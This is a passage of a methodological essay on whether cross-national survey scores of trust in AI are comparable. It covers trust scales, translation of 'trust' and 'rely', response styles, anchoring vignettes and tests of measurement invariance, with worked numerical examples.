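The Melbourne team's definition of AI, adapted from the OECD's, is at least as abstract as the one Gallup dropped. It describes "machine-based systems that infer from the input they receive" how to generate outputs. The team partly offset the abstractness by adding a list of everyday uses and a description of one application. It also ran two pilots, with 751 and 793 people, and asked them whether the new measures covered the concepts as defined. But all the pilot participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or Australia, and none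 in Nigeria or India, the two countries at the top of the ranking.

### Trust and distrust

The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI is the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They clustered the words that people associate with trust in machines and derived 12 statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the negative ratings and average all 12 into one trust score.

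The content of the scale is questionable. Seven of the 12 statements describe qualities of the system, so they measure perceived trustworthiness, and none is about whether the person would rely on it. The statement "I am familiar with the system" has little to do with trust, because a person can be familiar with a system that is always wrong.

The single score also assumes that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Jian and colleagues had reason to think so, since their ratings of trust and distrust correlated at between −0.95 and −0.96. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system performing well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not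 to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

Scores on the scale differed clearly between the two chatbots. Trust averaged 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, while distrust averaged 2.3 for the good chatbot and 4.8 for the bad one. The researchers then used factor analysis to compare whether a single underlying attitude or separate attitudes of trust and distrust better explained the correlations among the 12 items. The table gives three standard measures of how well each explanation fits.

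| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A single-factor model fails all three measures of fit. A two-factor model passes two but misses the first by some distance, so it fits better but not closely. The trust and distrust scores also relate differently to emotion, as positive feelings rose moderately with trust but fell only weakly with distrust.

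Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the items could also explain the result. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. They reply that theories of trust give good reasons to expect two attitudes. Those reasons make their reading plausible but don't show which explanation is right for these data. A scale with negatively worded trust items, such as "I am not confident in the AI", would help separate the effect of wording from a difference in attitude.

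McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors in the Jian scale, though the item "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. Their 270 American participants read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans or a medical app. Despite finding two factors, the researchers averaged all 12 items and got an alpha of 0.94, which shows that a questionnaire can have a high alpha even when it measures two things. The researchers also produced a three-item version, short enough to use repeatedly during a task. In two further studies, its scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intentions much as the full scale did. It is practical for an experiment, but three items are too few to measure trust and distrust separately.

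The distinction matters for national scores because the Melbourne survey measures trust on a single scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Scharowski and colleagues describe two kinds of people who could get the same score on such a scale. One has never used a chatbot and has no grounds for either trust or distrust. The other has used one a lot, and trusts it to write poems but distrusts it on scientific literature. Both might reasonably choose the midpoint, as 19% of the Melbourne respondents did. A government would want to inform the first person but could probably leave the second alone.

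### How far trust is separate from approval

Theories of trust usually divide trustworthiness into competence, benevolence (meaning well) and integrity (being honest and keeping to one's principles). Survey respondents do not always make these distinctions. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, gave 403 Americans an 11-item trust scale and found that benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966 after allowing for measurement error. They concluded that the two were indistinguishable and merged them into "human-like trust". "Functionality trust", the belief that the system is competent, remained separate.

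An experiment also gave stronger evidence than a correlation that human-like trust and functionality trust are separate. Before asking the questions, the researchers told half the participants that the chatbot was American and the other half that it was Chinese. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and left functionality trust unchanged. If both scores had measured only a general liking for the chatbot, the label should have changed both.

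No comparable experiment exists for the Melbourne scales, so the case for treating them as separate rests mostly on correlations. Noise in the answers weakens any correlation, so the 0.79 between trust and perceived trustworthiness is probably too low. The usual correction divides it by √(α₁α₂), where α₁ and α₂ are the alphas of the two scales. If both alphas were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.79 / 0.9, or about 0.88. That is well below 0.966, but high enough that many researchers would begin to doubt whether the scales measure two different concepts.

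Gillespie and colleagues distinguish trusting AI from finding it trustworthy because trusting involves risk, and they use that risk to explain why fewer people trust AI than find it trustworthy. The distinction is sound, but the difference in percentages is weak evidence that respondents make it. Two questions can measure the same attitude and still produce different percentages, just as a hard arithmetic test and an easy one produce different scores.

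For a ranking, the correlation between countries is the relevant one. In the published averages for the 47 countries, trust and perceived trustworthiness correlate at about 0.94. Ranking countries by either measure gives much the same list, with a few exceptions such as Japan and Israel.

Trust also correlates at 0.70 with acceptance, which is how far people accept or approve of the use of AI. One general liking for AI could explain figures like these, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG report contains enough correlations for a rough test. It includes a measure of confidence in institutions, from universities to technology companies, to develop and use AI in the public interest. Suppose that trust, acceptance, use of AI and this confidence have nothing in common except one general attitude. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their separate correlations with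 that attitude, from which it follows that

*r*(confidence, use) = *r*(trust, use) × *r*(confidence, acceptance) / *r*(trust, acceptance).

The published figures give 0.48 × 0.52 / 0.70, or about 0.36. The actual correlation is 0.40, so a single general attitude comes close.

Alternatively, confidence in institutions may lead people to trust AI, and that trust may lead them to use it. If confidence affected use only in this way, the two would correlate at 0.54 × 0.48, or about 0.26, which is well below the observed correlation. Allowing for noise in the trust score raises this only to about 0.29. Gillespie and colleagues don't claim that confidence affects acceptance only through trust, and their statistical model includes direct links between the two. But these figures give little reason to treat trust as the central mechanism rather than one more sign of a favourable attitude. A habit of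 choosing high numbers on every scale would also produce this pattern.

The team's model supports the same conclusion. It combines trust and perceived trustworthiness into one factor, and other answers in the questionnaire, such as expected benefits and confidence in laws and institutions, explain 79% of the variation in it, which is remarkably high for an attitude. It seems more likely that the supposed causes partly measure the same attitude than that the researchers have found nearly all the causes of trust. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their self-reported data, collected at one point in time, cannot establish causes.

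Perceived risk fits this picture less well. Across the 47 countries, average trust and average perceived risk correlate at only about −0.29, a weaker link than we would expect if people simply liked or disliked AI. India and Finland have the same average for perceived risk, 3.4 out of 5, although they are at opposite ends of the trust ranking. Japan, next to last on trust, ties with China for the lowest perceived risk. People who tend to agree with everything would weaken this correlation, so the true link may be stronger. Still, the figures fit the finding that trust and distrust are partly separate. The Melbourne trust score seems to measure how favourably people view AI but to be a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is.

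### What trusting people do

In the Melbourne data, trust correlates at 0.48 with how often people say they use AI. If both followed a bell curve, about 66% of the people in the top half for trust would also be in the top half for use, compared with 50% by chance. The two are related, but only loosely, and people can use AI often without relying on it, as when a translator uses a chatbot every day but checks every sentence.

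Trust and use can also move in opposite directions. In the 17 countries the team surveyed twice, the share of people who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% in 2022 to 56% in 2024, as willingness to rely on it also fell. Over the same period, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. One likely reason is that more employers had adopted AI, since the share of employees who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%.

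Intentions are much more closely related to trust. When McGrath and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the advice of the systems they had read about, a model including the trust score explained roughly 70% or more of the variation in their answers. But the situations were imaginary, and "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation".

The link is weaker in studies that observe reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research on automation and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was "quite low". They conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton's dissertation (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, suggests this is because dependence on automation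 that is always present also reflects its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and people's previous experience with it. For example, a radiologist with a hard scan may follow software that she doesn't much trust.

It also matters whether researchers ask about trust in a particular system or a general tendency to trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict whether they relied on an AI's help. Its own experiment tested whether the trust people report after one decision is linked to their likelihood of switching to the AI's answer in the next. National surveys are closer to measuring the general tendency, since most respondents are not using a particular product when they answer.

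One experiment found a higher figure than the review suggests. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI's help, and their stated trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. One participant described the effect of distrust: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

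That figure is hard to interpret. Participants saw different kinds of explanation or none, and the correlation was negative within each of the three conditions (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), meaning that people who trusted the AI more tended to follow it less. The overall correlation can be positive only if the conditions differed greatly in both trust and agreement with the AI. In that case, it mainly reflects which explanation, if any, people saw.

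Papers also differ on what to call the questionnaire score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations but calls the score "subjective reliance" instead of "subjective trust", so a reader could easily mistake its correlation of 0.425 for one between two measures of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring the attitude and the behaviour separately, partly because a person may highly trust a system that agrees with them without ever assessing its advice.

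The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how an attitude can change without changing behaviour. After rating their trust, participants debated a controversial topic with the chatbot, which was instructed to argue against their view. The model was the same under both labels. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The Chinese label, which had lowered human-like trust, made no detectable difference to how far they moved or how often they conceded a point. Changing one's mind in a debate is closer to behaviour than a trust rating is, but it is not quite reliance, because nothing depended on the outcome.

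The studies by Scharowski, McGrath and Liu and their colleagues all recruited only Americans, and none of the international surveys observes whether people actually rely on AI. So nobody yet knows whether a Nigerian who is "completely willing" to trust AI would follow its advice more often than a Finn who is "somewhat unwilling".

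## What do translation and answering habits do to the scores?

German has more than one word for "trust", so a German who takes the Melbourne survey in German gives an opinion on whichever word the translator chose. *Vertrauen*, the usual noun, is related to *treu* ("loyal"), and people use it of friends, doctors and banks that they expect to treat them honestly. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Trust as a Construct*, philosophers from Aristotle to the High Middle Ages discussed trust mainly as part of friendship between men. *Zutrauen* means believing that someone is capable of something. It implies no goodwill, and Germans also use the verb for misdeeds, as English speakers do when they say they wouldn't put something past a person. A German patient might believe a program can read her scan (*zutrauen*) but not trust it (*vertrauen*), because she doubts the company that stores the image.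 Her answer would then depend on which verb the translator chose.

Japanese has separate words for two kinds of trust. *Shinrai* means relying on someone, while *anshin* is the peace of mind of knowing that nothing will go wrong. In the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's theory, people have *anshin*, or assurance, when the other side in a long relationship would lose by cheating, and they need *shinrai* when they deal with strangers without that protection. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) argued that committed relationships play a larger part in Japanese society. In its survey, Americans were more trusting of people in general, while Japanese respondents saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. The Conversation's *Are some cultures less trusting than others?* describes two experiments in which Japanese participants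 were more trusting than British ones when they dealt repeatedly with the same person. So a Japanese respondent who reports low trust in AI may doubt the software, or may only miss the assurance that a long-standing supplier would give.

"Rely" is probably harder to translate into Chinese than "trust". *Xinren* is a fairly close match for "trust", but a translator can render "rely on" as *yikao*, which is neutral, or as *yilai*, which often suggests dependency. Someone happy to act on an AI's output might still hesitate to say she is willing to become dependent on it.

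Gillespie and colleagues quote their example questions in English, so it is unclear which words most of their respondents read. A poor translation of "trust" would probably have a limited effect on the scores. If "Trust AI systems" is the only one of the seven items that contains the word, a translation that lowers answers to that item by one point lowers the country's score by a seventh of a point. A poor translation of "How willing are you to", which begins every item, could distort the score much more, as could a poor translation of Edelman's single question.

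### Who are "most people"?

The best-documented problem of this kind concerns trust in people. For decades, researchers have compared countries by the share of respondents who say that "most people can be trusted", rather than that you need to be very careful. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) investigated which people respondents have in mind when they answer. They called the breadth of this group the radius of trust.

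Delhey and colleagues used data for 51 countries from the World Values Survey, which had added questions about trust in in-groups, such as family and neighbours, and out-groups, such as people of another nationality or people respondents were meeting for the first time. For each country, they estimated which set of answers was more closely related to the answer about "most people". If people who trust strangers also tend to trust "most people", the phrase probably includes strangers, but if the answer follows trust in neighbours instead, it probably refers to a narrower circle of people.

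In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant out-groups, so the question broadly measures what researchers had assumed. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?* found similar evidence in Europe, where people in 29 societies who trusted most people were also more accepting of cultural minorities. But Delhey and colleagues found that the radius of trust varied considerably. It was wider in rich countries and narrower in Confucian ones, and adjusting for it moved some countries a long way in the ranking. The Local's *Survey* (2011) reports that Asia's position changed, although Asian societies had a reputation for a wide radius.

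No translator could have prevented this, because "most people" is easy to translate but respondents differ in whom it brings to mind. Gallup's trial interviews suggest that "AI" is open to the same problem. To measure the radius of "AI", researchers would have to ask the same people about AI in general and about several particular systems, then check which answers correlate. The Melbourne data cannot be used for this because each respondent answered about only one of the four subjects.

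### Back-translation and team translation

To keep its questions equivalent across countries, the Melbourne team used back-translation, which works as follows:

1. A translator turns the English questionnaire into, say, Chinese.
2. A second translator turns the Chinese back into English, ideally without having seen the original.
3. The researchers compare the two English versions.
4. Where the versions differ in meaning, the researchers have the Chinese corrected.

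The comparison catches gross errors, such as a missing "not". It is much less likely to catch the difference between *yikao* and *yilai*, because a competent translator may turn either into "rely on", so the two English texts match. A stiff, word-for-word translation also tends to pass because it is the easiest kind to translate back, while a freer and more natural one may look wrong after back-translation.

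In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr tested the method on records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. She had additional people repeat the comparison between the original and the back-translation, and they identified flaws inconsistently. Native speakers then checked the translations themselves. Back-translation had uncovered some problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems.

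The Pew Research Center says that back-translation was once the standard check but a team approach is now more widely accepted. The usual version is TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, from the University of Michigan, recommend that two or more translators each draft a version independently. The team then meets to compare and refine the drafts, and an adjudicator signs off on one version. The team pretests this version on respondents, revises it based on the results, and documents its decisions throughout.

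The main advantage is that people discuss the translation in the language respondents will read. If one Chinese draft had *yikao* and the other *yilai*, the team would have to ask which the researchers meant. Good questionnaires come with notes that answer such questions in advance. The European Social Survey's notes on its trust items, reproduced in GESIS's *Social Trust Scale (ESS)*, define "take advantage" as exploit or cheat. A note for an AI survey could explain that "rely on" means acting on the output and does not imply dependency.

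The Melbourne study looks weakest in its pretesting. Its pilots took place in three English-speaking countries, so they could not show how people understood the translated versions. *Measurement instruments in international surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) distinguishes pretesting from checks on the data after the survey, and a good survey needs both. Even careful translation may not make averages comparable. In *An English-Language Adaptation of the Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, Nießen, Beierlein and colleagues used TRAPD to translate three German questions about trust in people into English. Their tests supported comparing correlations between Germany and the United Kingdom, but a ranking compares averages, which requires a stricter test.

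Comparing countries that share a language shows roughly how much of the AI ranking translation could explain. Australia and New Zealand both average 3.6 on trust, while Nigeria averages 5.3. English is Nigeria's official language, and Gillespie and colleagues let everyone answer in English, so most of the Nigerian graduates probably did. Little or no translation is therefore involved in this 1.7-point gap, which is most of the 2.1-point range from Finland to Nigeria. Words can still mean different things in Lagos and Sydney, but poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason Nigeria ranks first.

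Small changes in score affect rank much more in the middle of the ranking, where 31 of the 47 countries average between 3.5 and 4.1. If the Japanese wording lowered Japan's score from 3.8 to the published 3.5, that alone would put Japan behind ten countries it would otherwise have outranked.

### The same people in two languages

Researchers can separate the effect of language from that of nationality by giving bilingual people the same questions in both languages, or in one chosen at random. In *The role of language in cross‐national surveys*, Kuroda, Hayashi and Suzuki (1986) studied bilingual students in Japan and the United States. Students were more likely to choose a middle answer such as "it depends" when answering in Japanese than in English. American students did so too, so a Japanese upbringing cannot be the whole explanation.

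Kuroda and Suzuki later ran bilingual surveys in Arabic, English and Japanese in the United States, Egypt and Jordan. According to Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, people using Japanese were the most likely to choose a neutral answer, people using Arabic were the least likely, and English speakers came in between. If this still holds, the Melbourne scores for Japan and Egypt differ partly because people answered in different languages.

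Language can also change the opinions people express. In *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, researchers assigned 1,645 bilingual Latino adults to an interview in English or Spanish. They expected Spanish to increase support for COVID-19 health rules because they associated the language with norms of helping others, but people who answered in Spanish expressed weaker support. It would therefore be unwise to guess even the direction of the effect when correcting an AI survey for language.

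There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on trust in AI. The Melbourne survey offered an English option, but it can't substitute for an experiment because respondents chose their own language. In Egypt, for example, those who chose English are probably better educated and more used to English-language software than those who answered in Arabic.

### Agreeing, choosing end points and choosing the middle

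The preference for middle answers is a response style, a habit of answering that doesn't depend on the question's content. Other people tend to agree with any statement, or to choose the end points of a scale. Researchers have often found more agreement and more end-point answers in Latin America than in northern Europe, and more middle answers in East Asia. Horler and Yamazaki (1986) found that Japanese men and women gave about twice as many "undecided" answers as Americans. That figure and Kuroda's findings are decades old, so the size of the difference today is uncertain.

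A habit of choosing the midpoint can move a country's average and the percentage of its people willing to trust AI in opposite directions. Suppose 40 people out of 100 are somewhat willing to trust AI (5 on the seven-point scale) and 60 are somewhat unwilling (3). The average is 3.8, and 40% are willing. If half of each group choose the midpoint out of habit, the average rises slightly to 3.9, but the share who are willing falls to 20%. Japan's 28% may therefore understate how many Japanese people lean towards trusting AI, even if its average of 3.5 is about right.

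Choosing end points has the opposite effect. Someone who answers "completely willing" instead of "somewhat willing" scores two points higher, which raises the country's average but not the percentage who are willing. The gap between 79% in Nigeria and 25% in Finland therefore cannot come from Nigerians choosing the end of the scale more often, although the gap between the two countries' averages could partly come from that.

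A middle answer can also mean that the person has no opinion. Pew asked Australians to rate China's universities, technology and other achievements, with and without a "don't know" option. When the option was available, some people chose it instead of the middle of the scale.

The Melbourne team's quality checks address only part of this problem. The team removed people who gave the same answer to item after item only if they had also failed an attention check, so an attentive person who tends to agree would have stayed in the sample.

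### A check against perceived risk

If Nigerians scored high on trust because they tend to agree with everything, they should also report high concern about the risks of AI. But on average they report far more trust than Finns (5.3 versus 3.2 out of 7) and slightly less concern (3.2 versus 3.4 out of 5).

If we convert both scales to run from 0 to 100, Nigeria scores 35 points higher than Finland on trust and 5 points lower on risk. If a habit of choosing high numbers explained all 35 points, and Nigerians were as concerned about AI as Finns, Nigeria's risk score would also be 35 points above Finland's. It would then be 95, or 4.8 on the original five-point scale, but the actual score is 3.2. So the habit can explain the whole trust gap only if Nigerians are in fact much less concerned about AI than Finns are.

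A weaker habit could still explain part of the gap. Suppose that it adds *b* points to both of a country's scores, relative to Finland's. Suppose also that trust and concern are exact opposites, so that a country with *g* points more real trust has *g* points less real concern. Then

trust gap = *g* + *b*,

risk gap = −*g* + *b*,

and subtracting the second from the first gives *g* = (trust gap − risk gap) / 2. The table applies this to four countries, with all figures in points out of 100 relative to Finland.

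| Country | Trust gap | Risk gap | Habit (*b*) | Real trust gap (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 35 | −5 | 15 | 20 |
| India | 33 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| China | 30 | −8 | 11 | 19 |
| Colombia | 13 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

On these assumptions, Nigeria, India and China keep at least half of their lead over Finland, while Colombia loses nearly all of its own. Colombians rate both the benefits of AI (3.9 against 2.8 out of 5) and its risks (3.8 against 3.4) higher than Finns do. A habit of choosing high numbers would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that AI will change life a great deal, for better and worse.

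The assumption that trust and concern are exact opposites is also doubtful, since the two are only weakly related across countries. The values of *b* and *g* are therefore illustrations rather than estimates. The habit of agreeing may also matter less than the table implies. Unlike the trust items, the items on perceived trustworthiness ask people to agree or disagree. If this habit were the main cause of the gap between Nigeria and Finland, the gap should be larger on trustworthiness than on trust, but it is smaller, at 1.6 points out of 7 compared with 2.1.

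The risk check does not test for a wish to please. Respondents who want to please researchers they assume favour AI would report high trust and low concern, which is roughly what Nigerians report. Those who want to seem modern might do the same, and might also exaggerate how much they know about AI. Online surveys have no interviewer, which should weaken these motives, but there is no reason to think that it removes them or that they are equally strong in every country.

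### Anchoring vignettes

People may also use the same label, such as "somewhat willing", for attitudes of different strength. Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, are meant to correct for this. Respondents rate themselves and then rate short descriptions of imaginary people on the same scale. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate them should reflect differences in how they use the scale.

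An AI survey could describe two patients. Ben lets a program read his scans but asks a doctor to check every result. Amina accepts the program's results without asking anyone else. Respondents rate each patient's willingness to trust AI, as well as their own. Two respondents might answer as follows.

| | Herself | Ben | Amina | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in Lagos | 6 | 5 | 7 | Between Ben and Amina |
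| Respondent in Helsinki | 4 | 2 | 4 | Level with Amina |

The respondent in Lagos rates her own trust at 6 and the Finn rates hers at 4, but the order reverses when each woman's rating is compared with those she gave the two patients. The Finn puts herself level with someone who accepts the result unchecked, while the Nigerian puts herself below that person. Two vignettes give five possible positions, from below Ben to above Amina, and researchers can compare countries by these positions instead of the raw scores.

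Such reversals can happen in practice. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government does. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, but the order reversed when the researchers used the vignettes to adjust the answers.

One of the method's two assumptions is that respondents everywhere understand each vignette as describing the same level of trust. But respondents in Helsinki, where Amina could easily see a doctor, may see her behaviour as great trust, while respondents in a town without a radiologist may see it as necessity. Translating the vignettes can also introduce the kind of error they are supposed to correct.

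The other assumption is that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the characters. A respondent who wants to please the researchers may exaggerate her own trust but has little reason to exaggerate Amina's. The correction would then leave her exaggeration in the score, where it would look like real trust.

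## How can one test whether country averages are comparable?

Vignettes require extra questions, but researchers can also look for trouble in the answers they already have. If a scale has several items, they can check whether the gap between two countries is about the same on each. The usual test starts from a simple model of how a person answers an item:

answer = *τ* + *λ* × attitude + error.

The attitude here is trust in AI. The loading, *λ*, is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point. The intercept, *τ*, is how high answers to that item are at a given level of trust. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misclick. Gillespie and colleagues found that people are more willing to share information with healthcare AI than to rely on its output, so the sharing items probably have higher intercepts. Such differences between items don't distort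 a ranking as long as each item's intercept is the same in every country.

Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers, whatever their country or language group. Researchers test it in steps, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What has to be the same in countries A and B | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which attitude | The structure of the attitude |
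| Metric | Also the loadings: *λ*(A) = *λ*(B) for every item | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age or use of AI |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts: *τ*(A) = *τ*(B) for every item | Averages |

Temperature scales show why metric invariance is not enough for a ranking. Celsius and kelvin readings rise by the same amount when the air warms, so either scale can show whether ice-cream sales rise with temperature. But ranking towns by their raw readings would put a town at 10 degrees Celsius far below one at 283 kelvin, although the two are equally warm.

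The model gives the same result. If the loadings are equal, the gap between two countries' average answers to an item is

[*τ*(A) − *τ*(B)] + *λ* × [trust(A) − trust(B)].

A ranking treats the whole gap as a difference in trust, which is correct only if the first bracket is zero.

### A false gap from seven items

Suppose countries A and B have the same average trust, 4 on a seven-point scale, and every item has a loading of 1. In A, every intercept is 0, so every item averages 4. In B, a scandal over leaked health records has made people reluctant to give personal data to anyone, human or machine. This lowers their answers to the two items on sharing information by 0.8. The translator also chose a word for "rely" that suggests dependency, which lowers answers to another item by 0.5.

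| Items | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|
| Two on sharing information | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| One with the awkward translation | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| The other four | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All seven | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The false gap is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 7, or 0.3 points, which is enough to move a country in the middle of the Melbourne ranking by several places.

The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem. Subtracting 0.8 from everyone's answer to an item does not change how that item correlates with the others, so Cronbach's alpha would be the same in both countries. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but leave the average just as biased.

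### How much bias would reorder the ranking?

Conversely, if a seven-item average is off by a given amount, the errors on the individual items must add up to seven times that amount.

| Gap to explain away | Shift if one item is biased | If three items are | If all seven are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, between neighbouring scores | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4, Germany (3.5) and the United Kingdom (3.9) | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
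| 2.1, Finland (3.2) and Nigeria (5.3) | Impossible | 4.9 | 2.1 |

A slightly awkward translation of one item could reverse the order of two countries with neighbouring scores. The gap between Germany and the United Kingdom is harder to explain this way, and it is too large to be chance, because with about 1,000 people per country and a typical spread of answers the margin of error would be about 0.13. But bias worth half the gap would put Germany ahead of five of the 15 countries between the two and level with five more.

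The British lead may depend on which survey items are included. For their comparison with 2022, Gillespie and colleagues published a separate average for willingness to rely on AI, which leaves out generative AI and uses only items that were much the same in both years. On this measure, Germany scored 3.6 in 2024 and the United Kingdom 3.7. If the other omitted items made no difference, Britons would have to trust generative AI about 1.3 points more than Germans do (at least 0.6 after allowing for rounding) to produce the published gap of 0.4. That is possible, but larger differences on those items seem more likely. Germans also report less trust in AI than Britons do but accept it slightly more (2.9 against 2.7 out of 5).

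Comparisons between countries at opposite ends of the ranking are much safer. Bias would have to turn "somewhat unwilling" into "somewhat willing" on every item to erase the gap between Nigeria and Finland. Nigerians also score well above Finns on acceptance, at 3.9 versus 2.7. The 2022 survey did not include Nigeria, but it did include India, which leads Finland by 1.8 points on the reliance measure and 2.0 on the full trust scale.

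### What Melbourne's statistics show

A reader could mistake two kinds of statistic in the Melbourne and KPMG report for evidence that the countries are comparable. The first is the alphas in the methods appendix, which range from 0.81 to 0.96. The false gap in the example would not change them. The second, in an endnote, is the fit of the team's statistical model of trust and acceptance. The model covers 46,524 people and fits well, with a CFI (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.03, but it pools all the countries and estimates one set of loadings for everyone. A test of invariance would have to fit the model to each country separately, then force the loadings and intercepts to be equal across countries and check how much worse the fit becomes.

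The appendix reports no test of whether country averages are comparable, and none seems to have been published elsewhere. Gillespie and colleagues say that they validated the trust scale in earlier surveys and that the model resembles the one in their 2023 report. That suggests the pooled result is stable, but repeating a pooled analysis cannot show whether the scale works the same way in each country. The team also reports only differences above a minimum size, roughly 3% of the variation in answers. This threshold excludes trivial differences, but a shift in intercepts, where equally trusting people in different countries give different answers, could pass it as easily as a real difference in trust. With about 1,000 respondents per country and seven items, the team has enough data to run the test.

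### Scales that researchers have tested

In *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* (2025), Talik, Talik and Grassini compared 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. Each person rated four statements from 1 to 10. All three countries had alphas above 0.90 and the same factor structure, but the loadings were equal only after the researchers let the one for the statement about humanity differ between countries. Forcing the intercepts to be equal then lowered the CFI by 0.025, and researchers usually count a fall of more than 0.01 as a failure.

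| Statement | Poland | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Poles and Britons have the same overall average, 5.5, but Poles score 0.3 higher on the statement about AI improving their lives and Britons score 0.4 higher on the one about future use. Americans score 1.3 points higher than Poles on future use but only about 0.5 higher on each of the other statements. Age rather than culture may explain this, since the Polish respondents were about seven years older on average than the American ones, and a pensioner can think well of AI without expecting to use it. Talik and colleagues advise against comparing the three countries' averages.

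A pooled model can also fit well when intercepts differ between countries. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a 22-item scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* that covers emotional attachment, competence, good intentions and perceived risk. They tested it on 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. The pooled model had a CFI of 0.956, slightly better than Melbourne's. The loadings were equal in the two countries, but some intercepts were not, so the researchers had to let those differ. The same scale passed every level of the test when they compared men with women, so the problem was specific to the comparison between the two national samples.

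*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) used a different procedure. In Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia, 586 people watched a two-minute video about facial recognition and answered questions about trusting such a system. The researchers dropped two of the scale's 11 items because they worked so badly in some countries. One item on risk had essentially no connection with the other risk items in Mongolia. The researchers then tested whether the items combined into scores in the same way in each pair of countries, by comparing the real result with 1,000 random reshufflings of people between the two. Only three of the ten pairs passed on every part of the scale: Singapore with Brazil, Singapore with Estonia, and Mongolia with Malaysia.

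The paper treats these three pairs as comparable, which seems too generous for averages because the procedure doesn't test the intercepts separately. The samples were also small, at 107 to 133 people per country, and recruited largely through the researchers' own networks. A pair passes if the test finds no significant difference, which is more likely with small samples.

The largest of these studies, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), is about trust in scientists rather than AI. Yang and Ma reanalysed the answers of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to 12 questions. The loadings were close to equal but the intercepts were not, even among the 24 countries where the model fitted best. When the researchers weighted the samples to match the population, the model fitted poorly in 31 countries. These included Nigeria and India, which lead the Melbourne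 ranking of trust in AI, though the model fitted acceptably in both without the weights.

One scale may have passed this test. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (2026), Oksanen, Osma and colleagues asked people in 12 countries how confident they were that they could learn to use new AI technologies. The comparison between countries uses 13,796 of the study's 20,173 observations. Nearly a third of the total come from additional Finnish surveys, some of which questioned the same people twice. The table shows the CFI at each step for the three studies that published it.

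| Scale | Same structure | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts | Fall at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI, 3 countries (Talik and colleagues) | 1.000 | 1.000, with one item exempt | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| Trust in scientists, 68 countries (Yang and Ma) | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.921 | 0.029 |
| Confidence in learning AI, 12 countries (Oksanen and colleagues) | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.009 |

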